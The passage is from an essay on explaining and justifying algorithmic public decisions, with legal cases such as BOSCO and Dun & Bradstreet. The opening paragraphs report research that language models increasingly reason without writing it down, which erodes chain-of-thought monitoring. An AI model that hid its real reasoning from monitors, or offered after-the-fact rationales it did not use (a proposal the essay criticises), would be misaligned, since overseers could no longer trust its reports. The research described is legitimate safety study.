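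A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. A 2025 study by Emmons and others distinguishes reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that merely rationalises an answer. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain at least some of the real work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore consider reading this text a promising way to notice when an AI system intends to misbehave, but they describe the opportunity as fragile and the method as imperfect.

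More recent tests suggest that models rely less and less on written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected. One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026),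 OpenAI found that such unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying models get better at predicting text, and it expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

These studies are about supervising powerful AI systems, and none tested benefit decisions. But deciding whether to inspect the cleaner is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can solve such a problem without writing anything down can presumably decide about her without relying on its written reasons, so those reasons could be wrong or incomplete without affecting the result.

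The city could still use a language model without relying on the model's explanation of its own output. The model could read the cleaner's letters and payslips, fill in three fields (missed appointment, irregular income and recent move), and give the passage that supports each entry. The decision would then be based on the points table. The cleaner could check each entry against her own documents, and nobody would need to know how the model had found the passage.

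## Does following the steps show whether a decision is justified?

Suppose the fictional city keeps its points table and records every decision perfectly. The cleaner recomputes her score and gets 3, as the city did, so she knows the city applied its rule correctly. She may still think it wrong to send inspectors to people because their hours change from month to month, and her trace doesn't show whether it is.

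### Why a correct explanation is not enough

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. In its example, a model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a loan applicant is to default. One applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The explanation method SHAP starts from the model's average estimate of 0.4, adds 0.2 for the income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can see from this sum that the two defaults outweighed the stable job, but not whether they should have.

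Explaining the whole model does not show whether a decision is justified either. In the same example, recent defaults change the estimate by an average of 0.55 across all applicants, income by 0.35 and employment by 0.22. These figures rank the factors by how much they affect the model's estimates, which may differ from how much they ought to count. Tajouri and colleagues therefore argue that a decision also needs to be justified in the eyes of the person who receives it. They note that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its AI Act expressly requires such a justification.

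The researchers Henin and Le Métayer similarly argue, according to *Record Sufficiency*, that explaining an algorithmic decision system is not enough to make it legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. They hold that explanations and justifications differ in kind. A justification needs a norm from outside the system, and more detail about the system cannot supply one, just as measuring a wall more precisely will not show whether the building regulations allow it. Contestability is needed as well as justifiability because people can disagree about norms and need somewhere to argue about them.

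*Record Sufficiency* also compares its ten questions with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument. In Toulmin's terms, the city's claim is that it should inspect the cleaner, and its data are her move and her wages. The points table is the warrant, the rule that allows the step from the data to the claim. A warrant needs backing, which here is the regulation that allows the city to score people. The regulation answers a lawyer who asks why the inspection was valid, but it doesn't settle the cleaner's question of whether the city should have such a rule at all.

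### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò proposed design publicity in 2021 as an attempt to publish what people need to judge a justification. They want organisations to explain an algorithm by its purpose. One might similarly explain why a chair has four legs by saying that it has to stand firmly, without describing how the carpenter cut them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, mention design publicity as an example of the growing interest in applying justification to AI governance.

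The main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the entrance to keep out terrorists. Value transparency would require the owners to state the system's goals and why those goals are worth pursuing. The main goal is to prevent an attack, but the system should also be reliable and fair and not disrupt the match too much. A spectator could object that these goals leave out being able to watch football without a face scan.

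Translation transparency means publishing how the designers turned these goals into something a computer can measure. In the example, the system compares faces at the entrance with a database of pictures of terrorists. The vendor treats admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, so it trains the system to give as many correct answers as possible. The vendor considers the system fair if each kind of error is equally common across races and genders. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò expect ethicists to question this definition of fairness, and security experts to object that missing a terrorist is much worse than turning away a fan.

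A simple calculation supports the security experts. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist in the database. A system that never stops anyone makes one mistake, so it is right 99.998% of the time. A system that catches the terrorist but also stops ten innocent fans makes ten mistakes. The system that never stops anyone therefore scores better on the vendor's measure. Anyone who knows the measure can see this problem without understanding how a computer recognises a face.

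Performance transparency means publishing how well the system performs by its own measures and how the vendor tested it. The results may look good only because the test pictures were sharp and well lit, or because the training data contained few faces from some ethnic groups. Campaigners could also object to racial bias in how the database of terrorists was compiled.

Under the same scheme, the fictional city would have to publish its reasons for pursuing overpayments, its definition of an overpayment, its threshold of 3 and the rate of mistaken inspections in each income group.

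Loi, Ferrario and Viganò require the owner to declare what it considers relevant, which exposes it to criticism, but not to give reasons that persuade everyone. They expect people to revise the choices over time. This makes design publicity fairly easy to carry out, but an owner could publish everything and then ignore the criticism.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò still have to explain why an innocent fan should accept being turned away. They borrow from Rawls's account of procedural justice, in which an outcome is just if it results from just institutions that officials run impartially. If the design of an algorithm is justified and its owner applies it consistently, each decision is justified too, including the mistakes. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son without a draw. That would be unfair even though the lottery is fair. Organisations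 should therefore prove that they apply the same rule every time, and the three authors refer to the cryptographic methods of Kroll and colleagues for doing so.

By this argument, the cleaner's innocence alone doesn't give her grounds for complaint, provided the city can justify its rule. She should still be able to produce evidence that the city never considered. An appeal that everyone can bring on the same terms is part of the procedure, so it doesn't undermine consistency as a plea for special treatment would.

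### What counterfactual explanations leave out

The counterfactual explanation "If you had not moved, we would not have flagged you" rests on the assumption that the city may judge people by whether they have moved. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò object that giving people explanations of this type treats them as interested only in their own cases. The explanations don't include the information people need to judge whether the practice is acceptable. The properties that matter most for that judgement, such as how errors fall on different groups, appear only after a model has been applied to many cases.

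A counterfactual explanation can also mislead people about discrimination. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track race, a refused applicant may be told that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, with no mention of race. Conversely, an applicant who learns that he would have got the loan if he were of another race will suspect discrimination, although the designers may have included race to equalise error rates across groups.

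Pamuk raises a different objection, about power. Supporters of counterfactual explanations say that telling people how to get a better decision helps them plan their lives. Pamuk agrees that this gives people more power to reach their goals. But she argues that it also gives the state more power over them, because they have to take the advice on trust.

She imagines a child protection agency that uses a risk algorithm and tells parents what they must change to get their child back. The advice might be to turn up on time for appointments, but it might also be to give up alcohol, start mental health treatment or move house. Few parents would feel free to refuse. Parents also could not judge whether the advice made sense, because a counterfactual explanation does not give the reasons behind it. Someone also has to choose which of many possible changes to mention. If officials choose what they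 think is best for the family, that is paternalistic. If they choose the smallest change that would lower the score enough, they may ignore the family's interests.

Social workers already give parents instructions like these, but a parent can argue with a social worker. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The advice also implies that the problem lies with the parent, so it draws attention away from whoever designed the system.

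The agency's letters are hypothetical, so the example shows that the danger exists, but not how common it is. The objection is also stronger against counterfactuals used as advice than against those used as evidence. When the cleaner's colleague enters her wages under the right months and sees the flag disappear, she has found a mistake without being told to change her behavior. Still, neither woman has learned whether the city should be scoring wages.

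### Who gains from disclosure

Pamuk argues that publishing more about the model is not a remedy, because technical disclosure gives people both too much information and too little. People get parameters and calculations that don't correspond to anything familiar, but not the help they need to interpret them.

Citizens need experts to help them follow an algorithm's steps, and those experts have to make judgements. An expert who builds a simple model to approximate a complex one decides which parts to reproduce closely and which to simplify. An expert who checks for bias has to choose a definition of fairness. Government officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they also depend on experts, and citizens have no established way to hold these experts to account. Pamuk also doubts that publishing documents amounts to sharing power when everybody knows that the audience can't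 evaluate them.

She considers transparency useful for accountability but insufficient. Her criticism applies to the neural network, whose calculation for one recipient would fill 282 pages, but hardly to the points table, which the cleaner can read without hiring anyone.

### Five things to justify

Pamuk distinguishes five aspects of a decision that someone could be asked to justify:

1. why this particular case received this decision
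2. why the decision rule is justified
3. why the system optimises one measure and not another
4. how, and how well, its developers trained the algorithm to optimise that measure
5. how the system affects relations between people and the distribution of benefits and burdens in society

Counterfactual explanations and technical disclosure focus on the individual case and the rule. Pamuk would focus on the measure, the training and the effects on society, because a learned rule may not make sense even to the people who run it. If a child protection tool raises a parent's score because of her shopping habits, an official may be no more able than she is to explain why those habits matter. But the official can explain why the agency chose to predict one outcome rather than another, which errors it accepts and who is worse off as a result.

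She calls this kind of account a system-level justification. It covers the data, algorithm, decision rule, staff and outcomes together, and connects the technical choices to moral and political values. Officials have to give it in public, which fits her objection that Binns's test leaves out actual citizens.

### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke". The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, the government first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students any evidence or say how it was using AI to make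 decisions.

In Pamuk's example, a student given a counterfactual explanation might have learned that she would still have her visa if she had deleted the phrase "from the river to the sea". Other students would then have deleted it too, so the explanation itself would have discouraged political speech without helping anyone judge the policy.

Under technical disclosure, the government might have named the type of language model and listed the phrases it weighted most heavily. If verses from the Quran had been listed, people would have suspected bias. But they would have needed experts to interpret the weights, and even the experts might not have been able to do so.

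For a system-level justification, the government would have had to say how it defined "pro-Hamas" and "antisemitic", which examples it used to train the tool, and whose posts those examples came from. It would also have had to say whether it treated all terrorist groups alike, whether students from some countries lost their visas more often, and how it weighed mistakenly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser. People could debate these answers without seeing any of the tool's parameters. Pamuk applies the same comparison to the A-level grading algorithm and the Allegheny screening tool.

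She acknowledges that system-level justifications empower the public only where there is a critical audience, an effective way to sanction officials and a political culture in which accountability tends to work. A government that won't tell a student why she lost her visa is unlikely to volunteer its error trade-offs. The students also can't vote, so they would have to rely on citizens to take up their cause.

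Moving the focus away from individual cases also has a drawback. A student who lost her visa because the tool confused her with someone of the same name needs to see the evidence in her own case. A public debate about the definition of terrorism would not get her visa back. The rule is also worth examining when people can read it. The Finnish tribunal learned a lot by going through the scoring system's four attributes one at a time. Even the list of phrases would have been useful if officials had claimed to treat all terrorist groups alike but every phrase had concerned the same conflict.

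### Replacing transparency with justification

Babic and colleagues put even less weight on how a system works. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because that is easier than seeing his doctor. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

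Babic and colleagues want people to review automated decisions the way an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision. The appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the written decision are sound, and does not normally ask what really motivated the trial judge, who may have been a prosecutor and may favour the police. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model can be trustworthy even if nobody can explain it, provided that it is reliable and justifiable.

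Babic and colleagues describe an algorithm for the organ donation queue to show that understanding a system does not create trust. The algorithm is simple and public, and it weighs all the proper medical factors, but it also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less. That is a poor reason to care less about transparency, because a well-founded reason for distrust is very useful for public scrutiny. Patients would object to the sports car rule because they could read it. If the hospital had published only a justification based on medical need and the likelihood of success, they might never have found out about the rule. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding an algorithm can be enough to make people distrust it.

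In a separate paper, Savulescu and a colleague at the National University of Singapore argue that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary and that regulations should require justifiability instead. They imagine one AI system that makes recommendations and a second that produces arguments for them, even if those arguments don't match how the first system reached its recommendations. In their main example, a man with late-stage cancer comes from a culture where shared meals matter greatly. Partly because of his ethnicity, the first system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, which would spoil his enjoyment of food. If he learned only that his ethnicity had counted, he might reject good advice. An argument about food would help him see why the advice suits him.

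This is convincing for advice that people can check against their own values and are free to refuse. The cleaner's case is different because whether an inspection suits her values has nothing to do with why the city ordered it. A plausible argument written after the decision could also hide the real reason. The same paper discusses a bank whose system rejects a Black applicant because his credit score is below 720, although it typically rejects similar white applicants only below about 660. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each rejection looks reasonable by itself. The proposed remedy is to audit the stated reasons for consistency, but auditors can do that only if the bank keeps the inputs, reasons and results of many decisions, which make up much of a set of traces.

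Babic and colleagues are more sceptical of automatic justifications. They argue that facts about a case, or about what most people prefer, cannot determine which ethical principle should take priority, and that people should provide the justifications.

### Checking the reasons against the steps

Babic and colleagues admit that human decision-makers can invent false justifications, and that some justifications may serve only as an "opiate for the masses". They still see the duty to justify as a check on power, because it forces a decision-maker to commit to a statement that others can examine. This check works only if the others have something to compare the statement with.

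Babic and colleagues' own examples show that checking a justification can require examining the procedure. An appeals judge can ignore the trial judge's motives because there is a fixed trial record to consult. Even then, Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, because the real reason then matters. In another example, a hospital in a flu outbreak treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The hospital's justification may hold if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's tests are worse at detecting illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires examining how the hospital measures sickness, which is a step in the procedure.

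Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, recommend a framework in which an organisation first describes a decision in terms of its goals and then provides a factual record to show that it kept to them. If the record doesn't match the stated goals, people can hold the organisation responsible. For instance, if an organisation claims that its algorithm is race-neutral but a decision looks racially biased, the person concerned should be able to trigger a review.

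Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets for a system that the Austrian employment agency AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. They suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system meets those principles in practice. Without it, a jobseeker would have little more than the agency's own claim to have followed them. Kolářová and Schmude also expect people to accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they agree with an institution's objectives. This is a good reason to state the objectives, but also to check them, because an institution that lied about its objectives would benefit in the same way.

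The fictional city's file of reasons for its design choices could serve the same purpose. It would help people test those reasons, though some disagreement would remain.

| Choice | The city's reason | Evidence that would undermine it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every overpayment | Small sums add up | Accounts showing that recovering small sums costs more than it brings in | Whether recipients should come under suspicion for the city's own mistakes |
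| 2 points for irregular income | The city overpays casual workers more often | Random inspections that find the same rate in both groups | Whether that is a fair reason to suspect any one of them |
| Threshold of 3 | The extra overpayments found are worth the extra visits | Minutes showing that the city chose 3 to use up its inspection budget | Whether finding one more overpayment is worth 6.3 more mistaken inspections |
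| Home inspections | Phone calls would miss hidden earnings | A trial in which phone calls found just as many overpayments | Whether 3 points are reason enough to enter someone's home |

The evidence can refute the city's reason for a choice, but it cannot show that the choice is right. Suppose random inspections confirm that the city overpays about 11% of people with irregular income and only 2% of the others. The city's factual claim is then correct, but the cleaner can still object that she should not be held responsible for other casual workers. If the inspections find no difference, the city no longer has a reason for the 2 points. It might think of a better one, but a dated record would show that it did so only after the first had failed.

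### The walk-through that survives

Given these criticisms, a walk-through of the calculation alone is not enough to judge whether a decision is acceptable. It is still useful for finding wrong inputs and misapplied rules. To support a debate about normative assumptions, it must also cover the choices people made before the calculation and the results for everyone the system affects.

With that extension, the proposal comes close to its main rival, Pamuk's approach. Choosing a measure and training an algorithm to optimise it are steps too, and an organisation can record who took them and why. No individual's trace includes the effects that Pamuk wants officials to justify, but the city can calculate many of them by combining the traces of all its recipients with random inspections of people it did not flag. Her approach also requires an official to defend the choices in public, where the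 defence can fail, and records cannot replace that. The walk-through, in turn, helps the audience catch false statements by that official.

This version also partly works for an opaque model. If the city replaced its points table with a neural network, an official could still defend the definition of an overpayment, the use of wage records, the threshold and the home inspections, and could publish how often the network wrongly flagged casual workers. But nobody could give a reason for how the network combined irregular income with a recent move. The cleaner could ask why the city had chosen a model with a part that no one can defend, and the official would have to answer by showing what the city had gained from it.

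## What does the law let people see?

The cleaner can question the city's choices only if she can find out what they were, and the city may not want to tell her. Her rights depend on whether she asks as the person inspected or as a member of the public. This difference explains why two European rulings from 2025 treated technical detail differently. In February the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can't fulfil its duty to explain an automated decision to the person affected just by describing every step in detail. In September, in a case about public access to information, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills.

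### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her any more, and lost in 2019. CK knew her score and that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this was not enough to understand how it had arrived at the score.

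CK won but still got no explanation. The agency added nothing to what it had already told her, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that this was enough. CK took the city to court. The Vienna judges noticed that the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

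The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. She could then have recomputed her own score and compared it with other people's.

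The Vienna judges then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency must tell her which of her data it used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. If the result it told her differs from the one that led to the refusal, it must explain the difference.

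The court based this on the explanation's purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people contest certain automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them.

The ruling leaves some room for walk-throughs. The cleaner's trace is so short that a description of its steps would itself be a concise explanation. The neural network's 282 pages of multiplications would be too long to qualify. The ruling also doesn't stop an organisation from supplying the formula as well, for anyone who wants to check it.

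The words "actually applied" also rule out a proposal by Savulescu and a colleague for a second AI system that writes plausible arguments for a decision without regard to how the first system reached it. A language model's paragraph about an applicant's debts would not be enough either if the applicant's religion had been the deciding factor.

However, the court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's objection applies. CK might learn that she would have got the contract with a different address, but not why the agency thinks addresses should count.

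### Whom the right to an explanation covers

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. It can bind a credit agency even when another company makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

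It is doubtful whether the cleaner's inspection is covered. A court might decide that a home visit is not significant enough, or that an official made the decision after really examining her file. When a law authorises an automated decision, as it usually does for a public authority, the GDPR leaves the safeguards largely to that law. The GDPR's own guarantees of human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome apply to decisions based on a contract or on consent.

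Even where the right applies, it covers only the decision about the person who asks. The cleaner's neighbour, who has never claimed benefits, has no right under this law to learn how the city scores anyone.

### A widow and an electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies use BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy, to check whether an applicant qualifies. Stricter rules required everyone who already had the discount to register again by the end of 2018.

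Far fewer people got the discount afterwards. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, BOSCO approved close to 1.5 million people, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. The figures in Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) are 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that investigates public bodies, blamed the complicated procedure, the faulty program and the lack of information about why applications failed, so the gap between those eligible and those approved does not show how many people BOSCO itself wrongly refused.

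Some of the people BOSCO refused contacted Civio. One was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. She was entitled to the discount as a pensioner and widow even if her income was above the limit, but it rejected her automatically.

Her case differs from the cleaner's because the widow did not dispute the conditions for the discount, which are set out in a public royal decree. They were misapplied to her. Outsiders could not see how programmers had translated the decree into code, and BOSCO's answers did not include reasons.

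### Seven years of refusals

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council, which handles complaints about access to public information, ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law. The council rejected the ministry's arguments about national and public security, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a 2026 article by Susana de la Sierra Morón.

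Civio sued for the code and lost in 2021 and again in 2024. The courts agreed with the council about intellectual property and also accepted the security arguments that the council had rejected. The Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), reproduces the evidence that persuaded those courts, a report by an IT director at the industry ministry whose unit runs BOSCO.

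The director argued that an attacker who had the code could search it for a flaw that nobody else knew about. The ministry's staff would not notice an attack through it, and the software's makers would have no fix ready. The attacker would therefore have plenty of time to read or change BOSCO's database, which records applicants' incomes and disabilities and whether they are victims of gender-based violence. The attacker might also break into the ministry's other databases, use its computers to mine cryptocurrency, or commit fraud in its name.

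The National Court, which heard the second case, added an argument unrelated to hacking. It reasoned that BOSCO is only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that courts can still check whether the resulting decision complies with the law. On this view, the code is irrelevant because a judge can compare the widow's circumstances with the decree.

That may work for someone who already knows the refusal was wrong. But an applicant who receives no reasons has to work that out from the decree, and most people who need help with an electricity bill can't be expected to do so. De la Sierra Morón adds that applicants would have to complain under consumer law rather than bring an ordinary appeal against the state, because the final step is a private company leaving the discount off a bill. Even if a hundred applicants won separately, the error might still be in the program for the next applicant.

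At the Supreme Court's hearing in July 2025, Civio said that if it could not have all the code, it would accept the part that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the program contained the conditions set by law.

### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

The court gave Civio the full code but did not hold that source code must always be public, because Spanish law allows authorities to withhold information if disclosing it would harm certain interests. To withhold it, they have to show what harm disclosure would do in the particular case and weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing. Civio, which quotes the judgment at length, reports that the lower courts had not weighed the two and had taken the experts' assertions at face value.

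Several facts made the public interest in BOSCO unusually strong. The program decides automatically instead of advising an official, and it gives no reasons. An error in the program can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, whereas an official who misreads a form harms only one. The court also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly.

The government offered little support for its intellectual property argument. It referred to a "mere risk of potential harm" without explaining what the harm would be. The state owned BOSCO and had no plans to sell it, so the usual reason for protecting a program from competitors hardly applied.

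The court took the security argument more seriously, accepting that publishing code can create risks, but said that designers can generally foresee them and strengthen the system accordingly. If disclosure always counted as a security breach, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. Applicants' personal data are separate from the code, so Civio could have the code without the data. The court added that outside readers might find flaws the government had missed, and gave the example of Radar Covid, Spain's pandemic contact-tracing app.

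One app does not prove that publishing code makes programs safer, and the court called this benefit hypothetical. But the risk it was weighing was also hypothetical, and the court put the burden of proof on the government. This seems right, since only the government could look for weaknesses in the code and fix them before handing it over.

Civio had never applied for the discount, but the court regarded it as a "social watchdog" acting for the public. The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. CK, by contrast, had a right to an explanation because the decision was about her. Even in Spain, the ruling would not have given her a right to Dun & Bradstreet's code, because it concerns information held by the public administration.

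The two rulings are therefore compatible. CK needed an account she could understand, which a thick file of code would not have given her. Civio needed something it could test, so an intelligible summary would have been almost useless to it. A clear account of BOSCO from the ministry would probably have said that pensioners and widows could qualify, because that is how the program was supposed to work. The Supreme Court said that authorities must explain their algorithms understandably and also give access to source code where necessary.

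### After the ruling

The government still had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to a management report by Civio, which listed enforcing the judgment as a task for 2026. In August 2026, the case documents on Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* included BOSCO's functional analysis, its use cases and the judgment, but no source code. Civio's English-language news page, *News*, did not mention a delivery either. Civio has therefore published no findings from the code, and whether BOSCO contains further errors is still unknown.

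Civio found BOSCO's known errors without the code, by comparing complaints from rejected applicants with a public rule, and reported them in 2019. The code would be more useful for finding errors that nobody has complained about, or for proving that a particular instruction caused a refusal. If the government hands over the code it uses today, that code may differ from the version that refused the widow, so it might not show why she was refused.

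Scholars disagree about how the law should classify a program like BOSCO. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (Boix Palop, 2026) argues that an algorithm that determines official decisions in advance does the same job as a regulation, so authorities should publish it and give people guarantees equivalent to those for regulations. Boix Palop admits that most Spanish scholars have so far rejected this view. One of them, Alejandro Huergo Lora, thinks algorithms are more like individual administrative acts, and considered the early judgments against Civio correct.

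The dispute matters more for the fictional city's points table than for BOSCO, which is supposed to copy an existing regulation. If a regulation lets the city score people but doesn't set how many points irregular income is worth, the real rule is in the table. Residents have a strong case for seeing the table before the city scores anyone if it legally counts as a regulation. If legal scrutiny is limited to individual inspections, the 2 points may come up only when somebody complains about an inspection.

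Even full disclosure of code would reveal much less about a learned model. Boix Palop wants authorities that use such models to publish the training data and all available technical parameters as well. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO judgment, writes in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that effective control of AI systems depends on preserving a complete record of how people developed them and who was responsible at each stage. Civio's four requests of 2018 would have covered some of this for BOSCO, but a request limited to source code would not.

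Civio says the ruling now applies to any program that public authorities use and that affects citizens. The principle does apply that widely, but other requests could still fail because the facts that helped Civio may be missing. A program might only advise officials, or belong to a private supplier. It might also look for people who have been overpaid, as the fictional city's does. Spanish law allows limits on access to protect inspections, and the government tried to use this ground for BOSCO too, but the court dismissed it because the government had given no reasons. The city could argue that people would use the information to game the program, though that would hardly justify hiding the 2 points for irregular income.

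### How other laws compare

Few laws give people both a view of the rule and a way to attack it.

| Law or ruling | Who can ask | What they can see | Can they challenge the rule itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | The decision subject | An intelligible account of how the system used their data | Not through this right |
| Spain: BOSCO | Anyone | Source code, if no specific harm outweighs the public interest | Civio's case was only about access |
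| France: law of 2016 | The decision subject, and to some extent the public | The rules and how the authority applied them | Yes, in an administrative court |
| Italy: rulings of 2019 | People affected by the decision | How the authority built the algorithm, its data and its priorities | Yes, a court can review its logic and reasonableness |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not through this right |
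| UK: law of 2025 | The decision subject | Information about the decision | Not through this right |
| US: Houston teachers | Teachers facing dismissal | Enough to check their scores | They could attack its secrecy, but not the choice of measure |

France comes closest to requiring a walk-through. Under its Digital Republic Act of 2016, an authority that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the authority must disclose how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, the parameters and their weights in that person's case, and the operations the system carried out. The cleaner could use this right to get her whole trace. Larger authorities must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms.

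The French public's rights are weaker in practice than this suggests. FSFE notes that the law treats source code as a government document but that French courts have sometimes blocked access. A student union, for example, asked for the algorithms that universities used to sort applicants. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, refused the request because a special rule reserved this information for the applicants. The following year the Constitutional Council interpreted the law more generously and required each university to publish its criteria, though only after the admissions round.

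France also limits which systems an authority may use. The Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This rules out a model that keeps changing as new cases come in, but not obviously a neural network that the fictional city trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged. The city would still have to explain the network's results in detail, and previous attempts to do so with LIME and SHAP are not encouraging.

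Italian courts have required more than access to the code. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country, and some ended up far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In 2017 a court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. In judgment 2270 of 2019, Italy's Council of State held that an algorithm used for administrative decisions must be "knowable", which covers who wrote it, how they developed it, which data they selected and what priorities they built in. The teachers won because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which the court considered enough to invalidate the procedure.

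The Council of State treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in an unusual language. Judges must therefore be able to review whether the rule is logical and reasonable, as well as whether the computer followed it. By that standard, the cleaner could ask a judge why irregular income is worth 2 points. The judge might not agree with her, since a rule can be reasonable even if she would have chosen a different one.

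### Rights that depend on the kind of system

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of the system's output, so it would apply even when an official reviews each flag. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the person such a right.

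But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover BOSCO or the points table. The cleaner might gain a right to an explanation if the city replaced its readable table with a neural network, whose decisions would be much harder to explain. Boix Palop thinks the Act is not enough on its own to protect citizens.

It is also unclear when people will be able to use the right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed the duties for most high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then.

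Before 2025, the UK's version of the GDPR prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows them, but keeps strict limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Someone who objects to the rule behind a decision has to rely on other law, such as equality law or an application for judicial review.

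### The Houston teachers

American courts have considered similar questions under the constitution. From 2012 Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by a score that a software company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results. The score was meant to show how much each teacher had improved their pupils' progress, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low one. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the teachers argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away something like a protected job.

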